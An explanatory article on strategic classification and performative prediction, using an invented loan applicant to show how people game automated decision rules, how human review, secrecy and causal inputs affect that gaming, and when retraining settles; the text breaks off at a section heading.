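# How granting AI decisions autonomy invites strategic gaming of their inputs

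## What changes when a system decides alone

Banks, welfare offices, tax authorities and employers use automated systems to help decide who gets a loan, a benefit, an audit or an interview. Such a system applies a decision rule, which is a formula or trained model, to inputs, which are recorded facts about a person or case. In some organisations an employee still approves every result. Others have made an autonomy grant, meaning they let the output take effect without a person approving each case. Either way, people who want a particular result may change what they do, and some change the inputs. Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification, the design of decision rules for people who know the rule and adapt their inputs to it. The legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) complained in *The Algorithm Game* that most writing on automated decisions assumed a static world,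 in which a system produces a score and people accept it.

### One applicant, four arrangements

Dana, an invented applicant, wants to borrow $5,000. Her lender starts everyone at 50 points, adds one point for each $100 in the applicant's bank account on the day of application and two for each year in their present job, and subtracts one for each $200 of credit-card debt. Applicants who score at least 60 get the loan. Dana has $1,200 in the bank, three years in her job and $2,400 on her cards, so she scores 50 + 12 + 6 − 12 = 56. Her brother could lend her $400 for the afternoon, which would raise her score to 60.

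The lender wants to know whether Dana will repay, but nobody can observe that in advance, so it uses the bank balance as a proxy. Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that gaming requires loose proxies, because the weaker the tie between an input and what it stands for, the easier it is to change one without the other.

Suppose the system only advises, and a loan officer sees the score and makes the decision. Dana cannot be sure that 60 points will be enough, because that depends partly on which officer she gets and on what day. As Bambauer and Zarsky point out, officers also use proxies, sometimes ones they could not put into words, but they apply them less consistently than a machine does. Dana's officer may open her bank statement and notice a transfer from that morning. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of an interviewer who realises that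 candidates now wear suits only to look presentable, and stops giving the suit any weight. If the officer is fooled, the lender has made only one bad loan.

When the system's decision stands unless an officer overrides it, the lender's protection depends on which cases the officer reviews. Officers who mostly review contested refusals will miss Dana, because successful gaming ends in an approval, which applicants don't appeal. An officer who also checks a random sample of approvals has some chance of finding the transfer, so two lenders that both claim human oversight could have very different amounts of it.

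Without the officer, no employee reads the statement, and the 60 points count in full. Until someone changes the model, it returns the same result for the same inputs, so whatever works for Dana works for anyone else who has $400 and a brother willing to help. Cofone and Strandburg add that one model typically replaces many human decision makers, so a weakness in it exposes all the decisions they used to make separately. The lender learns that something is wrong months later, when loans start to go bad, and it may well blame the economy.

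In the last arrangement, the system also retrains itself on the results of its own loans. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) reports a similar distinction between automated AI, which follows its design, and autonomous AI, which also learns from its environment. If applicants with borrowed balances default more often, retraining will reduce the points for a bank balance and Dana's trick will stop working, even if no employee understood it. A rule that keeps changing is also harder to game, and Bambauer and Zarsky list frequent changes to the model among the defences available to designers.

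The correction also takes points from an applicant who really did save $2,000, along with those who borrowed the money. It comes late, because a borrower can take a year to default. The system receives repayment records only for people it approved, so an applicant it wrongly refused never appears in its data as a mistake. Cofone and Strandburg describe the same gap in parole data, where only prisoners whom a board has released can be rearrested.

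Engineers have long graded arrangements like these. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation, devised for the remote operation of undersea equipment. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) cites a simpler division, by whether human oversight is in, on or off the loop. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from capability. This matters here because a crude points table can have full authority over loans while a far better model only advises.

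But the user in these scales is the lender, and the scales don't include Dana. Whether she can get away with the $400 also depends on whether she knows the rule and whether anyone verifies balances, and the level of autonomy doesn't determine either.

### Gaming, improvement and selection

Borrowing the $400 is gaming because it changes an input to get a better decision without changing the quality the input stands for. By evening Dana has returned the money to her brother, and she is as likely to repay a loan as she was that morning.

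She could gain the same four points by paying $800 off her cards from several months' wages. That would be improvement, because she would owe less and be a safer borrower. Bambauer and Zarsky illustrate the difference between improvement and gaming with a health score that uses data from a fitness tracker. Someone who takes up exercise changes both the score and their health, while someone who straps the tracker to the dog changes only the score. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, explains that the technical literature treats this distinction as causal. Some inputs help produce the outcome, so changing them changes the outcome too, while others are only correlated with it.

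Selection is a change in who applies. A self-employed builder hears that the lender gives points for years in one job and doesn't apply. The lender's records are all still true, but its pool of applicants has changed. Bambauer and Zarsky classify this kind of avoidance as a gaming tactic and give the example of smugglers who choose roads without checkpoints. It seems better to treat selection separately from gaming, since checking the records won't reveal it.

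People's choice of response depends heavily on manipulation cost, which is the money, effort or risk it takes to shift an input by a given amount. Dana could gain four points through either a favour from her brother or months of repayments. Few people would do either for a $50 overdraft. Manipulation cost also varies between people. An applicant with the same finances as Dana but no relative with $400 to spare stays at 56. Bambauer and Zarsky expect wealthier and better-educated people to be generally better placed to game systems, because they have more resources for finding out how complicated rules work.

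An applicant can game an input without doing harm. Suppose Dana already has $400 in savings at another bank and moves it over before she applies. The transfer counts as gaming because it changes the input without changing her finances, but her new score describes her better than the old one did. Cofone and Strandburg would not object, because they are concerned only with behaviour that makes a proxy less informative about what the decision maker is looking for, and they count correcting a model's errors as a benefit. Counting altered inputs will therefore tend to overstate the harm.

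### Who can change an input

Dana applies once and knows little about the rule, but a loan broker who has sent the same lender two hundred clients knows much more, even if the lender has published nothing. The broker can tell her which day to apply or what to write on the form. The lender's own employee types in the figures and may also have a sales target to meet. One real case is a European bank where staff could change the inputs but not the decision.

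Bambauer and Zarsky restrict the word gaming to intentional acts by the person the algorithm assesses. That leaves out the broker and the employee, although a false figure has the same effect on the decision whoever enters it. Cofone and Strandburg think outright falsification of inputs is often unlikely, because the subject usually has no part in collecting or recording the data and could not hack into the database. This argument is convincing for an arrest record, but much less so when the person recording the data also gains from an approval. Letting the system decide alone could make this problem worse, because an employee who can no longer approve a loan directly can still edit the form.

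### How the data shifts

Altered inputs also cause distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Distribution shift comes in two forms.

Suppose the lender built its rule from 1,000 past borrowers. Of these, 200 had more than $1,500 in the bank, and 10 of those 200 (5%) defaulted. People then learn about the rule, and 400 of the next 1,000 borrowers have more than $1,500. Researchers usually call this change in the mix of inputs covariate shift. It doesn't necessarily hurt the lender. If the additional 200 people really saved the money and now default at 5% like the others, 20 of the 400 will default, and a large balance will still indicate the same risk of default.

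If the additional 200 borrowed the money for an afternoon, they will still default at their old rate, say 15%. That makes 10 + 30 = 40 defaults among the 400, or 10%. The same bank balance now goes with twice the risk. This change in the relation between input and outcome is often called concept shift. In Podimata's account of the standard models, gaming has this effect because it changes the reported inputs but not the person's true situation, which determines the outcome. Selection can produce either form of shift, depending on whether the people who come or stay away differ in ways that the inputs don't record.

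The lender can see a change in the mix within weeks by counting applications, but it cannot tell whether the new balances are real until enough borrowers have had time to default.

Economists described the same problem in the 1970s, in settings where people made all the decisions. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls helping in 1970 to estimate a stable relation between the money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank of England used it to argue for lifting direct controls on credit. The relation broke down within a couple of years, in his view largely because banks, now free to compete, offered much better rates on deposits. In other countries too, the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred measure of money. Goodhart stated the law now named after him in a paper for a 1975 conference. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's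 Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, which says that any pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) gave the general argument now known as the Lucas critique. An economic model summarises choices that people make in the light of the policies they expect, so a change of policy changes those choices and therefore the model itself. Economists therefore cannot use such a model to compare policies, "regardless of the performance of these models over the sample period". Similarly, a rule that predicted last year's defaults very well for Dana's lender may do badly once borrowers know that it determines who gets a loan.

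### Is autonomy the cause?

Gaming has two possible explanations, and they suggest different remedies. Autonomy itself may encourage it, because no person is there to notice the deception and people feel less shame about deceiving a machine. Or predictable rules and high stakes may encourage it whether a person or a machine decides. In that case, a clerk following a published checklist is as easy to game as a computer, and replacing the computer with a clerk would achieve little.

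Goodhart's and Lucas's examples support rules and stakes as the explanation for gaming, since the banks and taxpayers in them were responding to human authorities. Removing the officer tends to make decisions more predictable, but it doesn't have to. Cofone and Strandburg argue that models which combine many inputs in complicated ways are difficult to understand and to game, and Podimata notes that people seldom have full information about the rule they face. An opaque model acting alone might therefore be harder to game than the clerk.

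One laboratory experiment comes close to separating the two explanations. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, had 170 students each draw a card privately and report its number, from 1 to 6. One winner per session received €15 times the number reported, subject to a possible check. Of the 100 cards, 95 were twos, so nearly every higher report was a lie. Higher reports were more likely to be checked, and bigger lies were more likely to be penalized. The experimenter ran the check with numbered balls for some students, and a computer ran it with the same probabilities for others. Only some students knew the rules of the check.

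| Who checked | Rules of the check | Students who overstated | Average overstatement among them | Share of all students who overstated and reported a six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Known | 23 of 48 | 2.26 | 12.5% |
| Machine | Known | 20 of 41 | 2.40 | 9.7% |
| Human | Hidden | 17 of 43 | 3.06 | 20.9% |
| Machine | Hidden | 22 of 38 | 3.73 | 47.4% |

When students knew the rules, it made almost no difference whether a person or a machine checked, as expected if predictability matters more than the absence of a person. When the rules were hidden, the students who lied told bigger lies to the machine. That comparison rests on only 39 people and just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.044), and the share of students who lied did not differ significantly between the groups. Still, it is some evidence that the machine has an effect of its own, and Protte and Mir Djawadi cite earlier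 work by Cohn and colleagues, who found more cheating towards machines than towards humans when no one could detect a lie. The result is also evidence against hiding the rules of the check as a simple cure. It may not apply to hiding how inputs are scored, because all the students knew that a six paid the most, while a loan applicant often has to find out which inputs count and by how much.

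## Strategic classification: a lender publishes its approval rule

Suppose Dana's lender publishes its points table. It must now choose a rule knowing that applicants will read it before they apply. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this situation as a game, and most later theory builds on that model. Its opening example is school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books to predict success, but only until parents learn about the rule and fill their homes with books that nobody reads.

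### The game

The lender first publishes a rule f that assigns "approve" or "refuse" to every possible set of inputs, and it cannot change the rule afterwards. An applicant whose true inputs are x may then present different inputs y, at a manipulation cost of c(x, y). Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a move and the other responds.

The applicant's best response, written Δ(x), is whatever leaves her best off after she subtracts the cost. If approval is worth 1 to her, it works like this:

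- If f already approves x, she changes nothing.
- If f refuses x, she looks for the cheapest inputs that f would approve. She presents them if they cost her less than 1, and otherwise stays as she is.

Let h(x) be the true answer, which is "approve" for people who would repay. The lender's strategic error is the probability that h(x) differs from f(Δ(x)), meaning the share of applicants it misjudges after everyone has responded to the rule. Ordinary machine learning minimises the share for which h(x) differs from f(x), which is the right target only if people don't change their inputs. In this model, changing the inputs never changes h(x), so all adaptation counts as gaming.

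Hardt and colleagues prove that a good rule is easy to find when the costs of gaming are "separable". Roughly, this means that every set of inputs has a price, and an applicant pays the difference between the price of what she presents and the price of what she has. Anyone who can afford some approved set of inputs can then afford the cheapest approved set. The lender therefore loses nothing by replacing an intricate rule with a simple one that approves every set priced at s or more, and it only has to find the number s. It takes a sample of people whose true quality it knows, works out which of them would be approved after gaming at each candidate value of s, and keeps the value with the fewest mistakes. With a large enough sample, this comes as close as the lender likes to the best possible accuracy.

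For general costs, however, they prove that getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, even if the lender knows the true quality of every applicant. The easy case, separable costs, is also rather special. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that such costs make it free to move in at least one direction between any two sets of inputs. If one applicant has large savings and a new job, and another has small savings and an old job, one of them could take on the other's record at no cost.

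### One score and one cutoff

A single score avoids that problem because applicants only want to raise it. Suppose true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that any interval of length 0.1 contains a tenth of applicants. Applicants with a true score of 0.5 or above are qualified. Approval is worth 1 and raising a score costs 5 per unit, so nobody will raise a score by more than 0.2.

With a published cutoff of 0.5, all applicants between 0.3 and 0.5 raise their scores to 0.5 and get loans. They make up 20% of all applicants, and none are qualified. With a cutoff of 0.7, only people whose true score is at least 0.5 find it worthwhile to reach the cutoff, so the strategic error falls to zero.

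But applicants between 0.5 and 0.7, who were already qualified, now have to pay to pass. Someone at 0.69 pays 0.05, and someone at 0.51 pays 0.95. Total spending on manipulation is the same under both cutoffs, since in each case 20% of applicants spend 0.5 on average, but the higher cutoff shifts that spending from unqualified applicants to qualified ones.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average cost a qualified person would have to bear to get approved.

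| Cutoff | Wrong approvals, as a share of all applicants | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0.20 |

Milli and colleagues prove that the trade-off is unavoidable if better scores are harder to reach and worse ones take no effort. Any rule that is more accurate after gaming than the 0.5 cutoff also places a higher burden on qualified people. The burden added by each gain in accuracy can vary a lot, though. In the table, going from 0.5 to 0.6 removes half of the errors for a quarter of the full burden, and removing the other half adds the remaining three quarters. They recommend a rule between the two extremes in many real settings. One of their examples is disaster relief, where people who need help may find it very hard to change their records, but false claims use up scarce supplies.

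Milli's definition of social burden counts the effort a qualified person would need to get approved, even if she gives up instead. Braverman and Garg, in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), count only the effort that people actually spend. The two measures agree up to a cutoff of 0.7. At 0.8, applicants between 0.5 and 0.6 give up, and the social burden rises to 0.45 while effort spent per qualified person stays at 0.20. The second measure shows no further harm even though the lender now turns away a fifth of qualified applicants, so Milli's measure seems better for judging a lender.

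### Adding a reviewer

So far the system has decided alone. In this example, the cutoff is again 0.5, but an employee also reads the files and catches half of the altered ones, which the lender then refuses. The figure of one half is invented for illustration.

An applicant who alters her score now has an even chance of success, so trying is worth 0.5 to her and she will raise her score by at most 0.1. Only the 10% of applicants who score between 0.4 and 0.5 try. The reviewer deters half of the original attempts and catches half of the rest, so the lender wrongly approves 5% of all applicants, down from 20%. In general, if the reviewer catches a share r of altered files, the lender wrongly approves a share 0.2 × (1 − r)² of all applicants.

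If the reviewer sees nothing that the system does not, r is zero, the error returns to 20%, and the lender also has to pay the reviewer's salary. The benefit also shrinks quickly if the review is partial. A reviewer who reads a random quarter of the files and catches half of the altered ones among them has an r of 0.125, leaving about 15% wrong approvals.

In this model, a system acting alone with a cutoff of 0.7 makes no errors, so the lender doesn't need the reviewer for accuracy. The reviewer's advantage is protecting the lender without burdening honest applicants. The two defences also work badly together. With a cutoff of 0.7, the people who alter their scores are qualified, so a reviewer who rejects altered files rejects qualified applicants. Those between 0.5 and 0.6 no longer try, half of those between 0.6 and 0.7 fail, and the lender wrongly refuses 15% of all applicants.

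So the lender should choose the cutoff and the level of autonomy together. If it started with a reviewer and a cutoff of 0.5, then let the system act alone without changing anything else, its error rate would rise from 5% to 20%. Testing the scoring model on past applicants would not reveal this increase, because the model itself is as good as before.

### When manipulation costs differ

The cutoff of 0.7 works perfectly only because everyone has the same manipulation cost and the lender knows it. Suppose half of the applicants face a cost of 10 per unit, perhaps because they can't get $400 from a brother, and so can raise their scores by at most 0.1. The right cutoff is 0.7 for applicants with a cost of 5 and 0.6 for those with a cost of 10, but the lender has to publish one cutoff for everybody.

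| Cutoff | Wrong approvals (applicants with cost 5) | Wrong refusals (applicants with cost 10) | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 0.65 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 5% | 5% |

The percentages are shares of all applicants. Every cutoff from 0.6 to 0.7 misjudges 5% of them, and the lender's choice within that range only determines which applicants are misjudged. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves that, whatever weight the lender gives to each kind of mistake, a sensible cutoff wrongly admits only people with low manipulation costs and wrongly excludes only people with high ones. The exact tie in the table depends on evenly distributed scores, linear costs and equal penalties for the two mistakes. If a bad loan costs the lender more than a lost customer, the lender will choose 0.7, and all the errors will fall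 on qualified people with high manipulation costs.

Those who do pass also bear a greater burden. At a cutoff of 0.7, the social burden is 0.2 for applicants with a cost of 5 and 0.4 for those with a cost of 10. Hu and colleagues find cases where subsidizing the disadvantaged group benefits only the lender, which changes its rule in response and leaves both groups of applicants worse off.

Groups can also differ in their scores before anyone games the rule. Milli and colleagues looked at 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Raising the cutoff therefore widened the gap in burden between the two groups, given any fixed cost per point. The scores are real but the cost per point is an assumption, so the study shows who would need to raise their scores more and doesn't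 measure what anyone did.

### Giving manipulable data less weight

When costs differ, a high score may come from a good borrower or from a good gamer, and the lender can't tell which. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this problem for decisions of degree, such as an interest rate or a credit limit. Each person has a natural level η, which the lender wants to know, and a gaming ability γ. The lender observes x and sets the decision at βx + β₀, where β is the weight on the data. People inflate x in proportion to that weight and to their ability:

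x = η + mβγ

Here m stands for how easy the data is to manipulate. The lender's loss is the squared difference between its decision and η.

In the numerical case, m is 1 and the two traits vary equally and independently. With the best choice of β₀, the average loss is (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term is the harm from responding too little to real differences between people. The second is the harm from gaming, which grows quickly because a higher weight β both attracts more gaming and passes more of it into the decision.

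A naive lender fits its rule to data from before anyone gamed, and gets a weight of 1. Once applicants game that rule, the lender's loss is 1, the same as if it had ignored the data. If it keeps refitting the rule to new data, it can settle at a weight of 0.68, where the rule is the best fit to the data it produces, and the loss is about 0.32. The best weight is lower, at 0.59, with a loss of about 0.29. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely worsens the fit, and it reduces gaming enough to lower the overall loss.

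A lender would find it hard to keep the weight at 0.59. At that weight people game less, so the data becomes more reliable and a fresh analysis will give 0.74 as the best weight. If the lender adopts it, the gaming returns. A system that retrains itself on the latest data would make this change automatically unless somebody had built in a limit. Competition also pushes the weight up. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank which deliberately underuses credit data puts itself at a disadvantage to its rivals, so a competitive market would tend towards an outcome like the one at 0.68, and achieving a better one might require government intervention.

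Their result assumes that the lender cares only about η. If gaming ability is also worth knowing about, the advice can reverse. For example, a student who is good at preparing for tests may also be good at preparing for classes.

A yes-or-no decision can use the same idea if the lender is willing to randomise some approvals. Suppose that, in the worked example, the probability of approval rises steadily from 0 at a score of 0.4 to 1 at a score of 0.6. Raising a score by 0.1 then adds at most 0.5 to the probability of approval, which is worth 0.5 to the applicant, and costs at least 0.5. Nobody gains by manipulating their score, whether their cost is 5 or 10. The lender still misjudges 5% of applicants, the same as with the best single cutoff for the mixed population, but the errors now fall equally on both groups and nobody spends anything on manipulation. Braverman and Garg were the first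 to make the general case for randomised rules. Podimata notes that such rules may be legally problematic. Two applicants with identical files could get different answers. Dana's loan officer, whose standards vary from day to day, has a similar effect without an announced lottery.

### Would secrecy work better?

Hardt and colleagues doubted that a lender could avoid all of this by hiding its rule, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from past decisions. In Germany, campaigners asked the public to donate their data so that they could reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, the credit-scoring company. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) therefore assumes that applicants to a secretive lender will guess the rule and game the rule they have guessed.

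In the worked example with a single cost of 5, the result depends on which cutoff the lender hides. Suppose it hides 0.7 and applicants guess 0.69. Everyone between 0.49 and 0.69 raises their score to 0.69 and fails. Applicants between 0.69 and 0.7 also fail, because they think they have already passed and do nothing. The lender wrongly refuses all the qualified applicants between 0.5 and 0.7, so a guess that is off by 0.01 raises its error from zero to 20%. If the lender instead hides 0.5 and applicants guess 0.49, the gamers again stop just short, but none of them is qualified, and the error falls from 20% to zero.

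Secrecy thus helps a lender that has not adjusted its rule for gaming, and harms one that has raised its threshold because it expects good applicants to change their inputs to meet it. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the lender's error when applicants have to guess the rule, minus its error when it publishes the rule. They prove that everyone whose result changes when the rule is hidden goes from approval to refusal. The price must be positive if there are more than twice as many of these people as mistakes under the published rule. It can also be negative, as with the hidden 0.5.

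They tested this with 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending site, using a rule designed to withstand gaming. Simulated applicants learned the rule from a sample of other people's results. With small samples, secrecy added about 9 percentage points to the lender's error, and with 4,096 examples each it still added about 4. When samples were small, the lender also refused roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved under a published rule. One simulated user learned from her contacts on the site, most of whom had been refused. She drew the wrong lesson, changed her record and lost a loan she would have received on her true record. No real borrower changed anything in this study, and the "true" labels were Prosper's own risk scores, not repayments. The study tests the mechanism on realistic data but gives little evidence of how often it happens.

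In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) consider a lender that keeps updating its rule while applicants respond to an average of its past rules. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the lender's mistakes, either by the number of different starting records that applicants can make look the same or by a factor that grows with the length of applicants' memories. The increase might be much smaller for a typical lender.

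Publishing the whole rule isn't always best either. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) lets the lender release true but incomplete information, such as a list of factors that it ignores. In a simple version of one of the paper's examples, two thirds of applicants have a good record and one third have a bad one, which they can disguise as good. The disguise costs 0.75 and approval is worth 1. If the lender publishes the rule, the disguise guarantees approval, so all the applicants with bad records use it and are approved. If the lender discloses only enough for them to think the disguise has a 60% chance of working, its expected value is 0.6, which is less than it costs. They don't use it and the lender refuses them, while the good applicants pass without doing anything. The paper proves that finding the best disclosure is NP-hard in general,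 although it is easy in some cases where applicants consider all the candidate rules equally likely. The lender also has to know what applicants believe to begin with, which seems a lot to ask.

### Rewarding real improvement

The lender can also respond by choosing inputs that people can change only by becoming better borrowers. In the worked example, suppose that raising a score makes an applicant more likely to repay. With a cutoff of 0.5, applicants between 0.3 and 0.5 still raise their scores to 0.5, but doing so now makes them qualified. The 20% of applicants who were wrongly approved before are now good customers, so the lender has no reason to raise the cutoff.

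Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), ask when a rule can induce the mix of effort its designer wants. People in their model divide their effort between activities, some useful and some not, which together produce the inputs. If some rule that rewards higher inputs can induce the desired mix, then a weighted sum, such as a points table, can too. But if people can produce the same inputs with less effort in some other way, no such rule will work. Dana can borrow $400 for the afternoon far more easily than she can save it, so no number of points per $100 in her bank balance will induce her to save. The lender would have to record something else, such as her average balance over a year.

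To reward improvement, the lender would also have to know which inputs affect repayment. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, prove that any method for designing rules that reward improvement must solve a nontrivial problem of causal inference. Past loan records show that borrowers with long careers in one job repay more often, but not whether staying in a job makes people repay or whether steady people do both. A lender that guesses wrong will reward applicants for gaming its rule.

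The most optimistic result is in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026), which divides inputs into those that affect repayment, such as income, and those that are only correlated with it, such as education in the paper's example. Hidden circumstances also affect repayment, so some applicants have incomes that could go with either outcome. The lender uses only the causal inputs and sets a standard high enough to refuse these ambiguous applicants unless they improve. If they can all afford to improve enough to leave the ambiguous range, the lender's error after adaptation is zero. It stays at zero if people become willing to spend more, whereas a larger budget would make the 0.7 cutoff fail in the gaming version of the worked example.

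Góis and colleagues also dispute that a defensive lender must be bad for borrowers. Milli treats each person's quality as fixed. If quality can change, people may do better in the long run with a lender that anticipates their response, because successful gaming can leave them with a debt they can't repay.

Both conditions in the zero-error result are demanding. Hidden circumstances must not matter too much, and everyone in the ambiguous range must be able to improve, which Hu and colleagues' disadvantaged group cannot easily do. When these conditions fail, using only causal inputs discards other information that helps predict repayment. The evidence beyond the proofs comes from synthetic data. The lender would still need to verify causal inputs. Income may cause repayment, but the lender sees only a record of income, which an applicant can inflate with a forged payslip.

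### What real applicants do

Nearly all of these results assume that applicants know the rule, know their costs and respond perfectly. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) criticises the assumption that both sides know which inputs people can change and at what cost. It adds that the current rule affects later costs. For instance, a school's admission criteria this year influence how hard it will be for later applicants to meet them, in ways the school can't fully predict.

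If everyone responded perfectly to a cutoff of 0.5, a fifth of all applicants in the worked example would score exactly 0.5 and nobody would score between 0.3 and 0.5. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt argue in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) that such sudden jumps often don't appear in practice. They prefer a model in which people respond to a slightly wrong version of the rule. Podimata also describes work on people who misjudge how much each input counts and so overshoot the cutoff or fall short of it.

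Many people may not respond to a published rule. In Protte and Mir Djawadi's card experiment, fewer than half of the students overstated their number. Suppose that, likewise, only half of the applicants who could profit from altering their scores do so. A cutoff of 0.5 then produces 10% wrong approvals, while a cutoff of 0.7 produces 10% wrong refusals, because half of the qualified applicants below it don't alter their scores. The lender gains no accuracy from anticipating gaming, and it loses some if fewer than half of those applicants adapt.

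That break-even point is specific to this example and could be much lower elsewhere. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of how hard it would be for spammers to change their messages. The method beat a standard classifier even with little gaming, but spammers are probably more eager to adapt than people who want a loan.

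Milli and colleagues suggest that an institution could start with the ordinary cutoff and raise it gradually as people learn to game the rule. They mention romance novelists who swapped tips in private chat groups on how to exploit Amazon's recommendations. To follow this advice, a lender needs to know how many applicants are adapting and how much money or effort that takes. The theory assumes this information is known, but researchers can measure it, as one team did with phone users in Kenya.

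## Performative prediction and the failure of US subprime default models

In the last section's game, the lender chose its rule once. Real lenders refit their rules as repayment records arrive, and those records come from people who have already responded to the previous rule. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) developed a general theory of this loop. They call predictions performative when acting on them changes the data or the outcomes.

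Predictions can also change outcomes without gaming. A bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, and the larger payments then make default more likely, even though the applicant has not manipulated the inputs. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that it jams, although none of them wanted to deceive the app.

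### The distribution map

Perdomo and colleagues write θ for the full set of a model's adjustable numbers, such as the points that Dana's lender gives for savings. Their main tool, the distribution map D, links each possible model to the data that results from using it. D(θ) is the whole population of inputs and outcomes that a lender would meet if it made its decisions with model θ. For the published cutoff of 0.5 in the previous section, D(θ) was a population in which a fifth of applicants scored exactly 0.5. The map covers any kind of response, so the theory doesn't depend on a particular formula for manipulation costs. But the lender usually doesn't know the map either, so it can only try a model and see what data comes back.

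A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong the model is about a single case z, for example by squaring the gap between prediction and outcome. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

The difficulty is that θ appears twice. A lender that changes its model changes its predictions and also the population it has to predict.

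A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this model produces. A lender that retrains a stable model will get the same model back. In Frankel and Kartik's example of manipulable data, the stable weight was 0.68 and the optimal weight was 0.59.

### When retraining settles down

Suppose a lender predicts how many of every 1,000 loans to some group will default, and charges more interest when the prediction is higher. Ten would default at the lowest interest rate, and each predicted default raises the rate enough to cause another half a default. The actual number of defaults is then 10 plus half the prediction.

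The lender first predicts 0 defaults and sees 10. It retrains, predicts 10 and sees 15. Its next predictions are 15 and 17.5, and later ones approach 20. Retraining would not change a prediction of 20, because the resulting number of defaults would be 10 plus half of 20, which is 20.

If each predicted default caused another 1.5 defaults, the lender would predict 10, 25, 47.5 and then 81.25, and the number would keep growing until every borrower defaulted. Responses can also have the opposite effect, as in Frankel and Kartik's example, where a higher weight now leads to a lower one next time. A lender that starts with a weight of 1 and keeps refitting moves to 0.50, 0.80, 0.61 and 0.73, in ever smaller swings around 0.68.

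Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The three symbols mean the following:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data, a limit on how far the population moves when the model changes by one unit. They measure the move by the average distance one would have to shift the cases to turn one population into the other.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, meaning the least it curves upwards around its lowest point. If the loss is shaped like a steep bowl, a small change in the data moves the best model only slightly. If the bowl is nearly flat, the same change can move it a long way.
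- β is the smoothness of the loss, a limit on how quickly its slope changes when the model or the data changes.

For squared error in the example, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that ε is below 1. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. With ε at 0.5, that distance halves each round, from 20 to 10, 5 and 2.5.

If any one of the conditions is dropped, there are cases where retraining never settles, though it may still settle in many others. When Perdomo's team simulated credit applicants, retraining oscillated only if the applicants responded strongly enough.

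Sudden responses to predictions are a particular problem. Suppose a school gives extra help to a group of students whenever it predicts that their risk of dropping out is above 50%. The help always works, and without it they all drop out. If the school predicts 0%, everybody drops out, so it retrains and predicts 100%. Everybody then gets help and stays, so it retrains and predicts 0% again. Perdomo and colleagues give essentially this example of a case where no stable model exists. Any institution that acts on a cutoff could face a similar jump.

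### A stable model need not be the best one

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between stability and optimality with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose, for example, that the coin lands heads 65% of the time, plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. Retraining leads to a forecast of 70%, which is exactly right, since it exceeds 50% by 20 points and so adds 5 points to the 65%. The average squared error is 0.21.

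If the forecaster announces 80% instead, the coin lands heads only 72.5% of the time. The forecast is wrong, but the average squared error falls to 0.205. The exaggeration makes the coin more one-sided, so individual tosses become easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the error in the forecast. Retraining can't discover the improvement because it compares forecasts on tosses made under the 70% forecast, where a forecast of 80% has an average squared error of 0.22.

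The gap is small in this example because of a general bound. Every stable model lies within a distance of 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how quickly the loss changes as the data changes. If people hardly react to a model, ε is small, and a lender that simply retrains will end up close to the best it could do.

Looking for the optimum directly is much harder when people react strongly. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a lender can check whether a model is stable using only the data that model produces. To check whether it is optimal, the lender would have to know how every other model would affect the population. Testing those models in lending would take years and subject some applicants to bad rules.

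### Stability for any response

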